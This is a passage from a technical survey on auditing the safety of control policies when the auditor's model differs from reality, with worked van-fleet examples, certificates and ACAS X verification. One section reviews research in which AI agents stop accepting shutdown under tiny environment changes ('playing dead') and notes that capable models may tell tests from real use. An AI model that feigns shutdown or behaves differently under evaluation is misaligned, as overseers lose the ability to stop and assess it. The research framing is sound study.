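This gives one linear equation per state. Suppose a van can be on a clear road, too close to the vehicle in front, or in an accident. In each minute on a clear road, it gets too close with probability 10%, finishes its trip with probability 5%, and otherwise stays clear. When it is too close, the policy brakes 80% of the time and holds its speed 20% of the time. On the auditor's model, braking always restores a clear road, while holding leads to an accident 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the van too close. So

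$$F_{\text{clear}}=0.85\,F_{\text{clear}}+0.10\,F_{\text{close}}$$
$$F_{\text{close}}=0.80\,F_{\text{clear}}+0.198\,F_{\text{close}}+0.002$$

The solution gives an accident probability of about 0.744% for a van that is already too close and 0.496% for one on a clear road, so a trip that starts on a clear road just meets the 0.5% bound. If the policy braked only 70% of the time, the probability would be 0.85% and the policy would fail. Under a developer's model in which holding causes an accident only 0.1% of the time, the original policy's accident probability is 0.05%.

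*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability that a system stays within its safe states forever. It treats every violation as permanent, so a system that leaves the safe states and returns still counts as failed, and it gives a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state. In the long run, a system that never fails averages 1 per step and one that fails averages 0, so the expected average equals the probability of staying safe, with no discount factor needed.

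Omidi and colleagues use a linear programme to find the safest possible policy rather than to grade a given one, but an auditor can also use the result. If even the safest policy breaks the bound under the auditor's model, no developer can pass, and the auditor should reconsider the bound or the model.

### Policies too large to list

A neural network that acts on continuous measurements has no finite list of states. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, divide the range of inputs into cells and use a verification tool to find every action that the network could choose anywhere in each cell. They then assume the worst action in the cell and the worst cell that each outcome could lead to:

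$$F(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\sum_i p_i\,\max_{c'\in C'_i}F(c')$$

Here $A_c$ is the set of actions possible in cell $c$, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th outcome of action $a$, and $C'_i$ is the set of cells that this outcome could reach. The result may overstate the failure probability on the given model but never understates it.

The bound can greatly overstate the chance of an accident. Suppose the van's network brakes at some short distances and holds its speed at others, and the auditor treats "too close" as one cell. The auditor must then assume that the van always holds its speed in that cell, so an accident is certain once the van is too close. The calculated chance of an accident on a trip from a clear road becomes 67% instead of 0.5%. Katz and colleagues therefore keep splitting cells in which more than one action is possible, down to a minimum size. To make fewer calls to the slow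 verification tool, they first try the network at a cell's corners, because two corners with different actions show that the cell needs splitting. They obtained meaningful guarantees this way for aircraft collision avoidance networks.

A less demanding approach is to build a small copy of the policy from recorded runs. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) group similar states into the nodes of a graph, estimate the transitions between them from data, and pass the graph to Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models. They tested this on three simulated tasks. The graph preserved the policy's action in 83% of nodes on one navigation task, 51% on another and 37% on insulin dosing.

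Storm found between 5 and 11 violating trajectories per task. A simulation search that started from the riskiest states found 86 and 94 on the two navigation tasks. Le and colleagues then added a shield that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations, but the search still found 57 and 63.

The search counts are uncertain. The search flags a violation when a learned estimate of risk crosses a threshold, and it alters states to make them less familiar, so some flagged cases might never occur in use. Le and colleagues also treat any violation that Storm finds as proof that the policy is unsafe. That seems too strong when the graph has the wrong action in up to 63% of its nodes, because the real policy might never follow the path that leads to the violation. An auditor should replay each such path on the policy itself and put little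 weight on a pass from such a graph. The cells of Katz and colleagues produce false alarms but no false passes.

### Simulation and the number of runs

If the auditor can run the policy but cannot list its states, it can simulate many trips and count the accidents. Suppose there are none in $n$ independent trips. If the accident rate on the auditor's model were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate above $p$ with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

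$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For 0.5% this gives the 598 trips mentioned earlier, and for one in a million about 3 million.

A test that allows no accidents often fails good policies. A policy with an accident rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would have at least one accident in 598 trips about 45% of the time. The fleet policy that sends 4/9 of trips by the fast road has a rate of exactly 0.5%, so it would fail this test 95% of the time, although exact computation would show that it meets the limit. With 10,000 trips, the auditor can accept up to 38 accidents at the same confidence, and a policy with a rate of 0.3% would then pass more than nine times in ten.

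The auditor must also fix the number of trips in advance and restrict repeat attempts. A policy at the limit passes the 598-trip test by luck 5% of the time, but a developer who submits it ten times has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Without a known model, the guarantees become much weaker. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict how a system moves. They use 1,000 recorded trajectories to measure its errors, and from these they draw margins around its predictions that should contain a whole trajectory 90% of the time. Then they take 2,000 new starting points and count the number $|V|$ from which the system stays safe everywhere within the margins. Their lower bound on the probability of staying safe is

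$$\left(\frac{|V|}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

with $N=2000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Even if all 2,000 starting points pass, this comes to only 83%, a long way from the 99.5% that the fleet's auditor wants.

The bound is still good enough to compare training methods. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, Ma and colleagues' policies kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while the other methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20. Two of the other methods did well on drone control, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place. A system that does nothing can pass a safety check, so evaluators also have to check the reward.

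For very rare failures, the auditor can use *rare-event sampling*. One version, splitting, breaks the failure into more common stages. Suppose an accident that happens once in a million trips needs six stages in a row, each of which follows from the one before 10% of the time. The auditor simulates 2,000 runs towards the first stage, then starts 2,000 new runs from the states where that stage occurred, and repeats this for each later stage. Multiplying the proportions of runs that reached each stage gives the estimated accident rate. In the ideal case, these 12,000 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 16%. Ordinary simulation would need about 37 million runs for the same precision.

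Another version, importance sampling, makes accidents more common in the simulator and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. Both versions require a rough idea of how failures happen. If accidents can also happen without passing through the chosen stages, the runs may never include one of them, and the estimate will look precise but be too low.

### Reweighting the developer's records

The developer will usually have millions of simulated runs of the policy on its own model, $p_D$. The auditor can reuse them by giving more weight to runs that are more likely on the auditor's model:

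$$\hat C_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,C_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{p_A(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_D(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of run $i$. The policy's own probabilities would appear above and below the line, so they cancel. The auditor therefore never needs to see the policy, which may suit a developer with trade secrets, but it has to trust that the runs came from the policy under review.

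Suppose ten of 10,000 simulated trips by the fast road end in an accident on the developer's model. An accident is ten times as likely on the auditor's model, so each one gets a weight of 10, and the estimate is $10\times10/10{,}000$, or 1%, which is the auditor's figure for the fast road.

The trouble comes with longer runs, because the weights multiply. A useful measure is the average squared weight, since $n$ weighted runs are worth roughly $n$ divided by this number. For a single trip it is

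$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.001}+\frac{0.99^2}{0.999}\approx1.08$$

and almost nothing is lost. If each run has 100 steps with the same mismatch at every step, the average squared weight is $1.081^{100}$, or about 2,400, and 10,000 runs are worth about four. Most of these runs contain none of the events on which the models disagree and have a weight of about 0.4, while a rare run with three such events has a weight of more than 400. The estimate then depends mostly on whether the records happen to include a few runs of the rare kind.

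An auditor can avoid the long product by weighting each state by the ratio of its occupancy measures under the two models. But the auditor then needs the occupancy measure under its own model, and computing that is most of the work of the check.

Weighting the developer's records cannot recover events that are impossible under the developer's model. If that model has no ice, the records contain no icy trips, however many the developer supplies. The average weight gives a partial warning, because it should be 1 but will be about 0.9 if a tenth of trips are icy under the auditor's model. With long runs, the average often falls below 1 by chance, so a low average is a clear warning only for short runs.

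### Certificates

With a *certificate*, the developer does the hard computation and the auditor only has to check the answer. For a system with randomness, the certificate can be a *supermartingale*, a function $V$ of the state whose expected value never rises as the system runs. The auditor confirms that $V$ is never negative, that it is at least 1 in every failure state, and that in every other state

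$$\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,V(s')\le V(s)$$

The probability of ever failing from the starting state $s_0$ is then at most $V(s_0)$. If 2% of runs reached a value of 1, the expected value would be at least 0.02, and because the expected value cannot rise, $V(s_0)$ must also be at least 0.02.

For the van, the developer might supply 0.005 for a clear road, 0.0075 for too close, 1 for an accident and 0 for a finished trip. The auditor checks two lines:

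$$0.85\times0.005+0.10\times0.0075=0.005\le0.005$$
$$0.80\times0.005+0.198\times0.0075+0.002\times1=0.007485\le0.0075$$

Both hold, so the failure probability is at most 0.5%. The auditor did not have to solve any equations or trust the developer's software.

The inequality contains the model's probabilities, so a certificate made for one model may fail on another. The values 0.0005 and 0.00075 form a valid certificate for a failure probability of 0.05% on the developer's more optimistic model. On the auditor's model, the second line comes to about 0.00255, far above 0.00075, so the certificate fails. The policy still meets the bound on that model, as the first certificate shows. An auditor who rejects a certificate should therefore ask for a new one before rejecting the policy.

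For a system with no randomness, the usual certificate is a *barrier function*. It is negative wherever the system may start and positive in every unsafe state, and it cannot go from negative to positive while the system runs. If the states are continuous, the auditor has to prove such conditions over whole regions, which requires specialised software.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies a related idea to neural networks. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that defines which actions are acceptable in each state. For a car following another, a computer-checked proof establishes that a car whose controller stays within the envelope will never hit the one in front. A tool for analysing neural networks can then check, without simulating any traffic, that the network's output lies within the envelope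 in every state the proof covers. On a standard test problem, vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, Teuber and colleagues proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and, in the unsafe ones, mapped all the regions where the network fails.

### ACAS X: a second model of aircraft motion

Outside researchers have also checked a real aircraft collision avoidance system, ACAS X, against their own model on a very large scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners have carried for decades. When another aircraft comes too near, ACAS X gives the pilot an advisory such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

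The designers described encounters as a Markov decision process on a grid of states and computed a huge table of scores, with one for every advisory in every state. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, carries a large penalty, and disturbing the pilot carries a small one. Because near collisions are only penalised, the optimisation itself sets no limit on how often they happen.

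Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, built a separate model that has no probabilities and in which aircraft move continuously instead of jumping between grid points. The pilot starts to comply with an advisory within a given delay and with at least a given acceleration, but may otherwise respond in any way the advisory allows. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight. An earlier team had analysed a Markov decision process based on the designers' own, and Jeannin and colleagues point out that this analysis inherited many of the design's assumptions, including the errors from the grid.

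For each advisory, they derived a region in which it is safe. In the simplest case, where the pilot reacts at once and the aircraft meet head-on, the condition is that at every future time $t$

$$|r-r_v t|>r_p\quad\text{or}\quad w\,(h-h_n(t))<-h_p$$

Here $r$ is the horizontal distance, $r_v$ is the closing speed, and $h$ is the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft. The constants $r_p$ and $h_p$ are 500 ft and 100 ft. The sign $w$ is $+1$ for advisories that set a minimum climb rate and $-1$ for those that set a maximum. The term $h_n(t)$ is the height that the pilot's aircraft gains relative to the intruder if the pilot complies as weakly as the advisory allows. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that, in their model, advisories meeting this condition never lead to a near mid-air collision.

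The condition covers all future times, which makes it slow to test, so it was also proved equivalent to a longer formula that a computer can evaluate directly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this case to show how a safety proof for one version of a formula can carry over to an equivalent version without being redone.

They then compared the regions with version 13 of the ACAS X tables. The tables hold scores for 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance, angle and previous advisory, and the comparison took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory broke the condition while another available advisory met it.

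In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft/s, so they pass after 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s, and the intruder starts 600 ft higher and is descending at 25 ft/s. If neither pilot does anything, the pilot's aircraft climbs 660 ft and passes 560 ft above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 68 ft. Unless a later advisory corrects the first, the aircraft then pass about 32 ft apart vertically, a near-collision caused by the system.

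About 15 billion of the 196 billion states checked against this condition, or roughly 8%, were counterexamples. The designers considered many of these false alarms, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. In tests of the full system on encounters built from these cases, later advisories resolved many of them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition, which also accepts a first advisory if a later one can still make it safe. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most about 0.14% of all states.

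Those counts need careful reading. With almost no vertical acceleration before the pilot complies, the results were:

| Pilot starts to follow the first / second advisory after | Counterexamples (millions) | States where no advisory passes (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s / 1 s | 266.3 | 11.03 |
| 1 s / 2 s | 99.7 | 11.27 |
| 3 s / 5 s | 39.2 | 11.51 |
| 5 s / 7 s | 31.6 | 11.64 |

Counterexamples fall by almost nine-tenths because a counterexample requires a safe alternative, and fewer states have one when pilots are slower. An auditor who looked only at the middle column would wrongly conclude that slower pilots make the system better.

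The comparison was also limited to the states stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test, not a verification. Their conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some counterexamples pose no danger.

The ACAS X team independently found the do-not-climb problem in simulations and was fixing it in a later version. The outside researchers also built a set of difficult encounters from their counterexamples and shared it with the designers for further testing. Their check used an independent model, but its funding was not independent because it came from the FAA office in charge of collision avoidance.

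### Encounter models and changed assumptions

Counting states does not give an accident rate, because a situation that arises every day counts the same as one that may never arise. To estimate rates, aviation authorities rely on *encounter models*, which are probability distributions over the ways two aircraft come into conflict. Researchers fit these models largely to radar tracks. Analysts draw many encounters from such a model and simulate each with and without the collision avoidance system. They divide the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 would mean that the system removes 90% of the risk. Analysts can also count the near-collisions that the system causes, as in the do-not-climb case.

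These simulations include more realistic detail than the proofs, but Jeannin and colleagues note that they cover only a finite number of encounters and offer no formal guarantee. The two kinds of check complement each other well because the proofs find dangerous geometries however rare they are, and the encounter models show how much those geometries matter. However, the encounter models are not fully independent of the design. MIT Lincoln Laboratory published an early report on the optimisation behind ACAS X and an encounter model for US airspace, and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both.

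A verdict also applies only to the exact policy the auditor checked. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns. Its table of advisories is so large that engineers proposed compressing it into neural networks. Many researchers then checked properties of the networks alone, such as whether they give no alert when the other aircraft is far away. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, working backwards from collisions to see whether the system could reach them. They found encounters in which the compressed version of an early prototype leads to a collision.

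Changing the auditor's model has the same effect. The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues assume that the intruder flies straight, but one that accelerates vertically at an eighth of $g$ for ten seconds ends up about 200 ft from its expected path, twice the required vertical separation. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, which required deriving new safe regions and proving them correct.

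The guarantee also changed. On the earlier model, a safe advisory avoids a collision however the pilot follows it, whereas the game guarantees only that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids one. Cleaveland and colleagues also had to cap the intruder's acceleration, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. If the cap is too low, the proof doesn't cover some real encounters, and if it is too high, hardly any advisory counts as safe.

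## How much margin to leave for error in the auditor's model

The fleet policy that barely met the 0.5% bound on the auditor's model had an accident rate of 1.44% on real roads, mainly because the auditor had estimated the fast road's rate at 1% when it was 3%. An auditor who expects some error can set a stricter bound on the model than the one required on real roads. How much stricter depends on how much a small error in the model can change the estimated accident rate.

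### From one wrong step to a whole run

The usual measure of error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the fast road it is 2 percentage points, or 0.02. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the auditor's model $p_A$ and the deployment environment $p_*$ over all states and actions.

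The *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002, converts $\varepsilon$ into a limit on the error in cost. Fix a policy, and let each step cost between 0 and $c_{\max}$. Write $V_A(s)$ and $V_*(s)$ for the expected discounted cost from state $s$ on the model and in the world. The immediate cost is the same in both, so they differ only in what follows:

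$$V_*(s)-V_A(s)=\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(p_*-p_A\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,V_A(s')+\sum_{s'}p_*(s'\mid s,a)\big(V_*(s')-V_A(s')\big)\Big]$$

The sum with $p_*-p_A$ is the effect of one wrong step. Since $V_A$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ from one outcome to another changes its average by at most $\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The other sum is the disagreement that remains from the next state onwards, which is at most $D$, the largest disagreement at any state. So

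$$D\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The limit includes two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, one for how much cost can follow an error and one for the number of steps at which an error can occur. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and an error of 1%, the limit is 99, while the total cost can be at most 100.

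Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this looseness to double counting. The usual proof adds another $\varepsilon$ of error probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. They instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which replaces one factor of $1-\gamma$ in the denominator with $1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon$. This lowers the limit in the example to about 50, and they show that no smaller limit holds in general.

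For a probability of failure within $H$ steps, with no discounting, the argument is shorter. Imagine the model and the world running side by side, with matching random draws wherever possible. At each step they part with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and until they part they agree on whether the system has failed. Hence

$$|F_*-F_A|\le H\varepsilon$$

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) proves a version in which the error may vary from step to step. The overlap argument gives $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, which is exact for a system that never fails in the model but fails with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step in the real world. When $H\varepsilon$ is small, the two limits are almost equal, so an auditor who wants a smaller margin needs to know more about the system than $\varepsilon$.

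### Tightening the constraint

*Constraint tightening* means certifying the policy against a stricter bound than the one that has to hold. If the cost in the world can exceed the cost on the model by at most $m$, then

$$C_A(\pi)\le d-m\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C_*(\pi)\le d$$

Suppose a system runs for 1,000 steps with a 0.5% bound on failure, and the auditor certifies it at 0.25%. The remaining 0.25 points cover $H\varepsilon$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at most $0.0025/1000$, or 2.5 in a million. Learning a distribution over $N$ outcomes to within a distance $\kappa$ takes on the order of $N/\kappa^2$ samples, a standard result that *Efficient average-case population recovery in the presence of insertions and deletions* (2019) restates. With $\kappa$ set to 2.5 in a million, $1/\kappa^2$ is $1.6\times10^{11}$. The auditor would need that many samples for every state and action, which would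 take about 5,000 years each at one sample per second.

The figure is so high partly because a model this accurate could be used to judge every possible policy, even if all its errors were in the worst direction. Testing one finished policy in the real world would take only the 598 failure-free runs mentioned earlier. But each run would put people at risk, and avoiding that is a large part of the reason for having a model.

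For the fleet, each trip is one step, so errors don't accumulate. Even so, an error of 0.02 requires a margin of 2 percentage points, which is four times the bound, so even the slow road fails.

Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem that uses tightening for fleets of ride-hailing cars. The operator wants idle cars where demand is highest, while a city may want them spread out so that every district has service. Let $h(\mu)$ measure how spread out the cars are when $\mu$ is their distribution over the city, and let $h_{\min}$ be the required minimum. Suppose that the predicted distribution $\tilde\mu_t$ at step $t$ is within a distance $w_t$ of the real one, where distance means how far cars would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of this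 distance, then

$$h(\tilde\mu_t)\ge h_{\min}+L\,w_t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(\mu_t)\ge h_{\min}$$

because the real value can be at most $L\,w_t$ below the predicted one. The margin shrinks as the operator collects data. In simulations built on vehicle records from Shenzhen, the trained policy met the requirement throughout a three-hour evening peak, and after about 80 simulated days it matched a policy trained with the true model. The guarantee rests on the assumption that the true behaviour lies within the model's stated error margins. In an audit, that is the assumption the parties are most likely to dispute, and they may be unable to settle it before monitoring in operation has produced some data.

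Tightening the bound also requires slack, meaning a gap $\zeta$ between the bound and the lowest cost that any policy can reach. On the auditor's model of the fleet, $\zeta$ is 0.4 points, since the slow road has an accident rate of 0.1%. With a larger margin, no policy would pass. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) avoids this by making the margin a small fraction of $\zeta$, but this requires more data. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), a system with $S$ states and $A$ actions that learns by trial can find a good policy with about $SAH^3/\eta^2$ samples if violations up to a small tolerance $\eta$ are acceptable. If no violations are acceptable, it needs about $SAH^5/(\eta^2\zeta^2)$ samples, so halving the slack quadruples the data needed.

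### Counting errors only where the policy goes

The lemma applies the worst error anywhere in the model to every step. Following the same derivation through step by step, with the model and the world exchanged, gives a finer limit:

$$|F_*-F_A|\le\sum_{s,a}n_A(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)$$

Here $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the error at one state and action, and $n_A(s,a)$ is how many times, on average, the policy takes that action there in the auditor's model. The auditor can compute $n_A$ without knowing anything about the world. States the policy never reaches in the model add nothing to the sum, however wrong the model is about them, because the real system could reach them only through an earlier error that the sum already includes.

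For the fleet, suppose the auditor knows that its accident rates could be off by 2 points on the fast road and 0.1 points on the slow one. With a share $f$ of trips on the fast road, the condition becomes

$$\underbrace{1\%\,f+0.1\%\,(1-f)}_{\text{rate on the model}}+\underbrace{2\%\,f+0.1\%\,(1-f)}_{\text{margin}}\le0.5\%$$

and $f$ can be up to 10.7%. An auditor with the true figures would have allowed the same share. The match is exact because the real errors happen to be as large as the auditor feared, and in the dangerous direction.

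The gain is also large in the earlier example of the van that sometimes gets too close to the vehicle in front. A trip lasts about 22 minutes on average, but the van holds its speed while too close only about once in two trips. Suppose the auditor is sure of every number except the accident probability on those occasions, which it puts at 1%, give or take 0.2 points. Applying that error to every minute would require a margin of about 4.5 points, while applying it only to those occasions requires 0.1 points. With the 0.1-point margin, the policy that brakes 80% of the time now fails, since its accident rate on the model is 0.496%. A policy that brakes 83% of the time has a rate of 0.41% and needs a margin of 0.08 points, so it passes.

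The auditor must still know the model's errors in the situations the policy reaches, and the auditor's data may come from other situations. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that measures error on the data and adds a term for how much the policy differs from the policy that produced the data. If the data come from human drivers and the software drives quite differently, that term may make up most of the margin.

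In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) prove a related bound for a modeller who is unsure which of several models is right. They wanted robots to explore only where they could still get home. To get the bound, they evaluate the policy on the average of the possible models and subtract, for every step the policy takes, the average distance between the possible models and that average.

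Without the subtraction, the average model can be badly misleading. Suppose a door on the way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model it opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get home, but actually the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. The robot makes two attempts on average in that model, and subtracting a correction of 0.5 for each gives a guaranteed probability of getting home of $1-2\times0.5=0$, which is a valid but very cautious bound.

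### Using known structure

An auditor needs far less data when physics determines most of the model. If the only unknown is the chance of one rare event, about 1.2 million trials without that event are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 2.5 in a million. This is about 100,000 times fewer trials than the general figure.

Structure can also stop errors from accumulating. Rabiei and colleagues study systems such as a small drone, whose tilt affects its position but whose position does not affect its tilt. They train the policy on a simplified model in which the drone takes any commanded tilt at once. On the real drone, a separate controller has to bring the tilt to the commanded value, and for a while it lags behind. If the policy's failure probability is at most $\delta$ on the simplified model, then on the full one it is at most

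$$\delta+\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error in tilt, $\alpha$ is the share of the error that survives each step, and $\beta$ is the new error per unit of change in the command. $D$ is the total change in the command over the run, and $L$ relates errors in tilt to errors in the drone's movement. The number of steps does not appear, because the controller keeps correcting old errors. However, $D$ grows with time if the drone keeps manoeuvring, so the margin stays fixed only for a flight that settles down.

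In simulation, Rabiei and colleagues varied the tilt controller and ran each version from 100 starting points. The drone broke its limit only with slow, poorly damped controllers. The results support the predicted trend but provide little evidence about the size of the margin, since 100 runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%.

### Models that overstate danger

An auditor can do without a distance altogether if the model errs on the side of danger. Let $P_A$ and $P_*$ be the Markov chains that the policy produces on the model and in the world, and $F_A(s)$ the failure probability from state $s$ on the model. A pass carries over if, at every state that the system can reach in the world,

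$$\sum_{s'}P_*(s'\mid s)\,F_A(s')\le\sum_{s'}P_A(s'\mid s)\,F_A(s')$$

and if $F_A$ is 1 in everything that counts as a failure in the world. In words, the real next step must be no more dangerous, on average, than the modelled one, with danger measured by the model's own failure probabilities. The right-hand side equals $F_A(s)$, so $F_A$ is then a supermartingale certificate for the world itself, and the real failure probability is at most $F_A$.

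The error in the auditor's model can be very large, as long as the model overestimates the risk. Suppose that in the model, vans on a clear road get too close in 10% of minutes, but the true rate is 2%. A margin based on the distance between the model and reality would exceed 100%, but the condition holds and the auditor needs no margin.

The condition depends on the policy, because $F_A$ does. A model in which all the through traffic takes the fast road may overstate the danger for vans on that road and understate it for vans on the slow one. So a claim that a model is conservative must specify the policies it covers. Robust methods, which train against an uncertainty set, avoid this problem by evaluating each policy under the model in the set that is worst for that policy.

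Overestimating the hazards in a model does not protect against a hazard the model omits, such as the rear-end collisions mentioned earlier. Suppose holding speed while too close really leads to an accident 1% of the time, and the auditor doubles this to 2%. A policy that brakes 89% of the time then passes with an accident rate of 0.49%. But the model has no traffic behind the van, so it assigns braking zero probability of causing an accident. If 0.3% of braking manoeuvres end in a rear-end collision, the real accident rate is 0.84%. The condition then fails when the van is too close, even though every accident probability the auditor considered was at or above its true value. Doubling the 2% again would not fix this, because the van would still have to brake about twice per trip.

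When it isn't obvious whether a quantity is more dangerous if it is higher or lower, a best estimate with a margin weighted by how often the policy visits each state is safer than a pessimistic value. Neither approach helps with a hazard that nobody has thought of, unless the auditor adds a general allowance for unlisted causes of failure. The size of that allowance is largely a matter of judgement.

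### When a tiny change removes shutdown

In the cases so far, a small error has had a small effect, at least over a short run. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, found a case where the effect is not small. They ask whether an AI system that accepts being shut down in one environment will also accept it in a similar one. The system cannot leave the shutdown state, and in the original environment every nearly optimal policy reaches that state within a limited number of steps on average.

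Gunter and colleagues then add a state that resembles shutdown, except that one action there earns a tiny reward $\delta$ and returns the system to operation with probability $\delta$. Every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The change can be arbitrarily small, but afterwards no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down. They call this "playing dead".

The result does not contradict the simulation lemma, because the two measure distance differently. The result uses a *bisimulation metric*, which counts two states as close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar futures, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance of escape is almost the same as shutdown. In total variation, which the lemma uses, replacing shutdown with that state is the largest possible change wherever an action used to lead to shutdown for certain. The replacement also puts real shutdown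 out of reach of every policy, including those that would have chosen it. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that slight disturbances make safe systems unsafe. It is better evidence that an auditor can mistake a sleeping program for one that has shut down. If a program has a one-in-a-million chance of waking each second, it will probably look shut down throughout a ten-minute test but will almost certainly wake within two months.

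Gunter and colleagues prove that stability returns if shutdown is *isolated*, meaning that no other state in the changed environment closely resembles it. Suppose every policy within some tolerance of the best reward shuts down within $N$ expected steps in the original environment. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment where shutdown is isolated, every policy within half that tolerance shuts down within $N+1$ expected steps. They warn that the environments may have to be extremely similar for this to hold.

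For a single fixed policy they need a different assumption, that its action probabilities change smoothly with its inputs, as a language model's do. They add up all the changes in transition probabilities, plus a term for how far the inputs have moved. For small enough changes, the probability of ever shutting down falls by at most this total multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)\,|S_{\text{safe}}|$$

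where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of shutdown states and $\lambda$ is close to 1 for a system that takes a long time to stop. With $\lambda=0.99$ and one shutdown state, the multiplier is 10,100, and a total change of one in a million could cost a full percentage point. Gunter and colleagues concede that such bounds may be too weak to be useful. They add that a more capable language model will be better at telling tests from real use, which pushes its internal representations of the two further apart and weakens the bound.

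Eventual shutdown is also a poor safety standard. A system that resists for a year and then stops would meet it, and so would one with a small random chance of stopping at every step. An auditor can instead require shutdown within $H$ steps of a command. Missing that deadline is a failure over a limited time, so the margin $H\varepsilon$ covers it for a finished policy. This holds only if the model keeps real shutdown separate from every state in which the system could start again.

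## Training to the auditor's bound: the optimisation problem

The developer has a harder task than the auditor. It must find a policy that passes the audit and, subject to that, maximises reward on its own model. When reward and cost come from the same model, this is a standard problem with an efficient solution. When they come from different models, the problem can become very hard, and training methods that work with one model can fail.

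### One model: a linear programme and a price

Suppose first that the developer uses the auditor's model for the reward as well. It helps to look for an occupancy measure instead of a policy. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that it starts in $s$. The developer solves

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$
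$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d$$

The equation for each $s'$ is bookkeeping: visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals. Everything is linear in $x$, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of states. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, credit the approach to Altman's 1999 work on constrained MDPs. The best policy then follows by division:

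$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}$$

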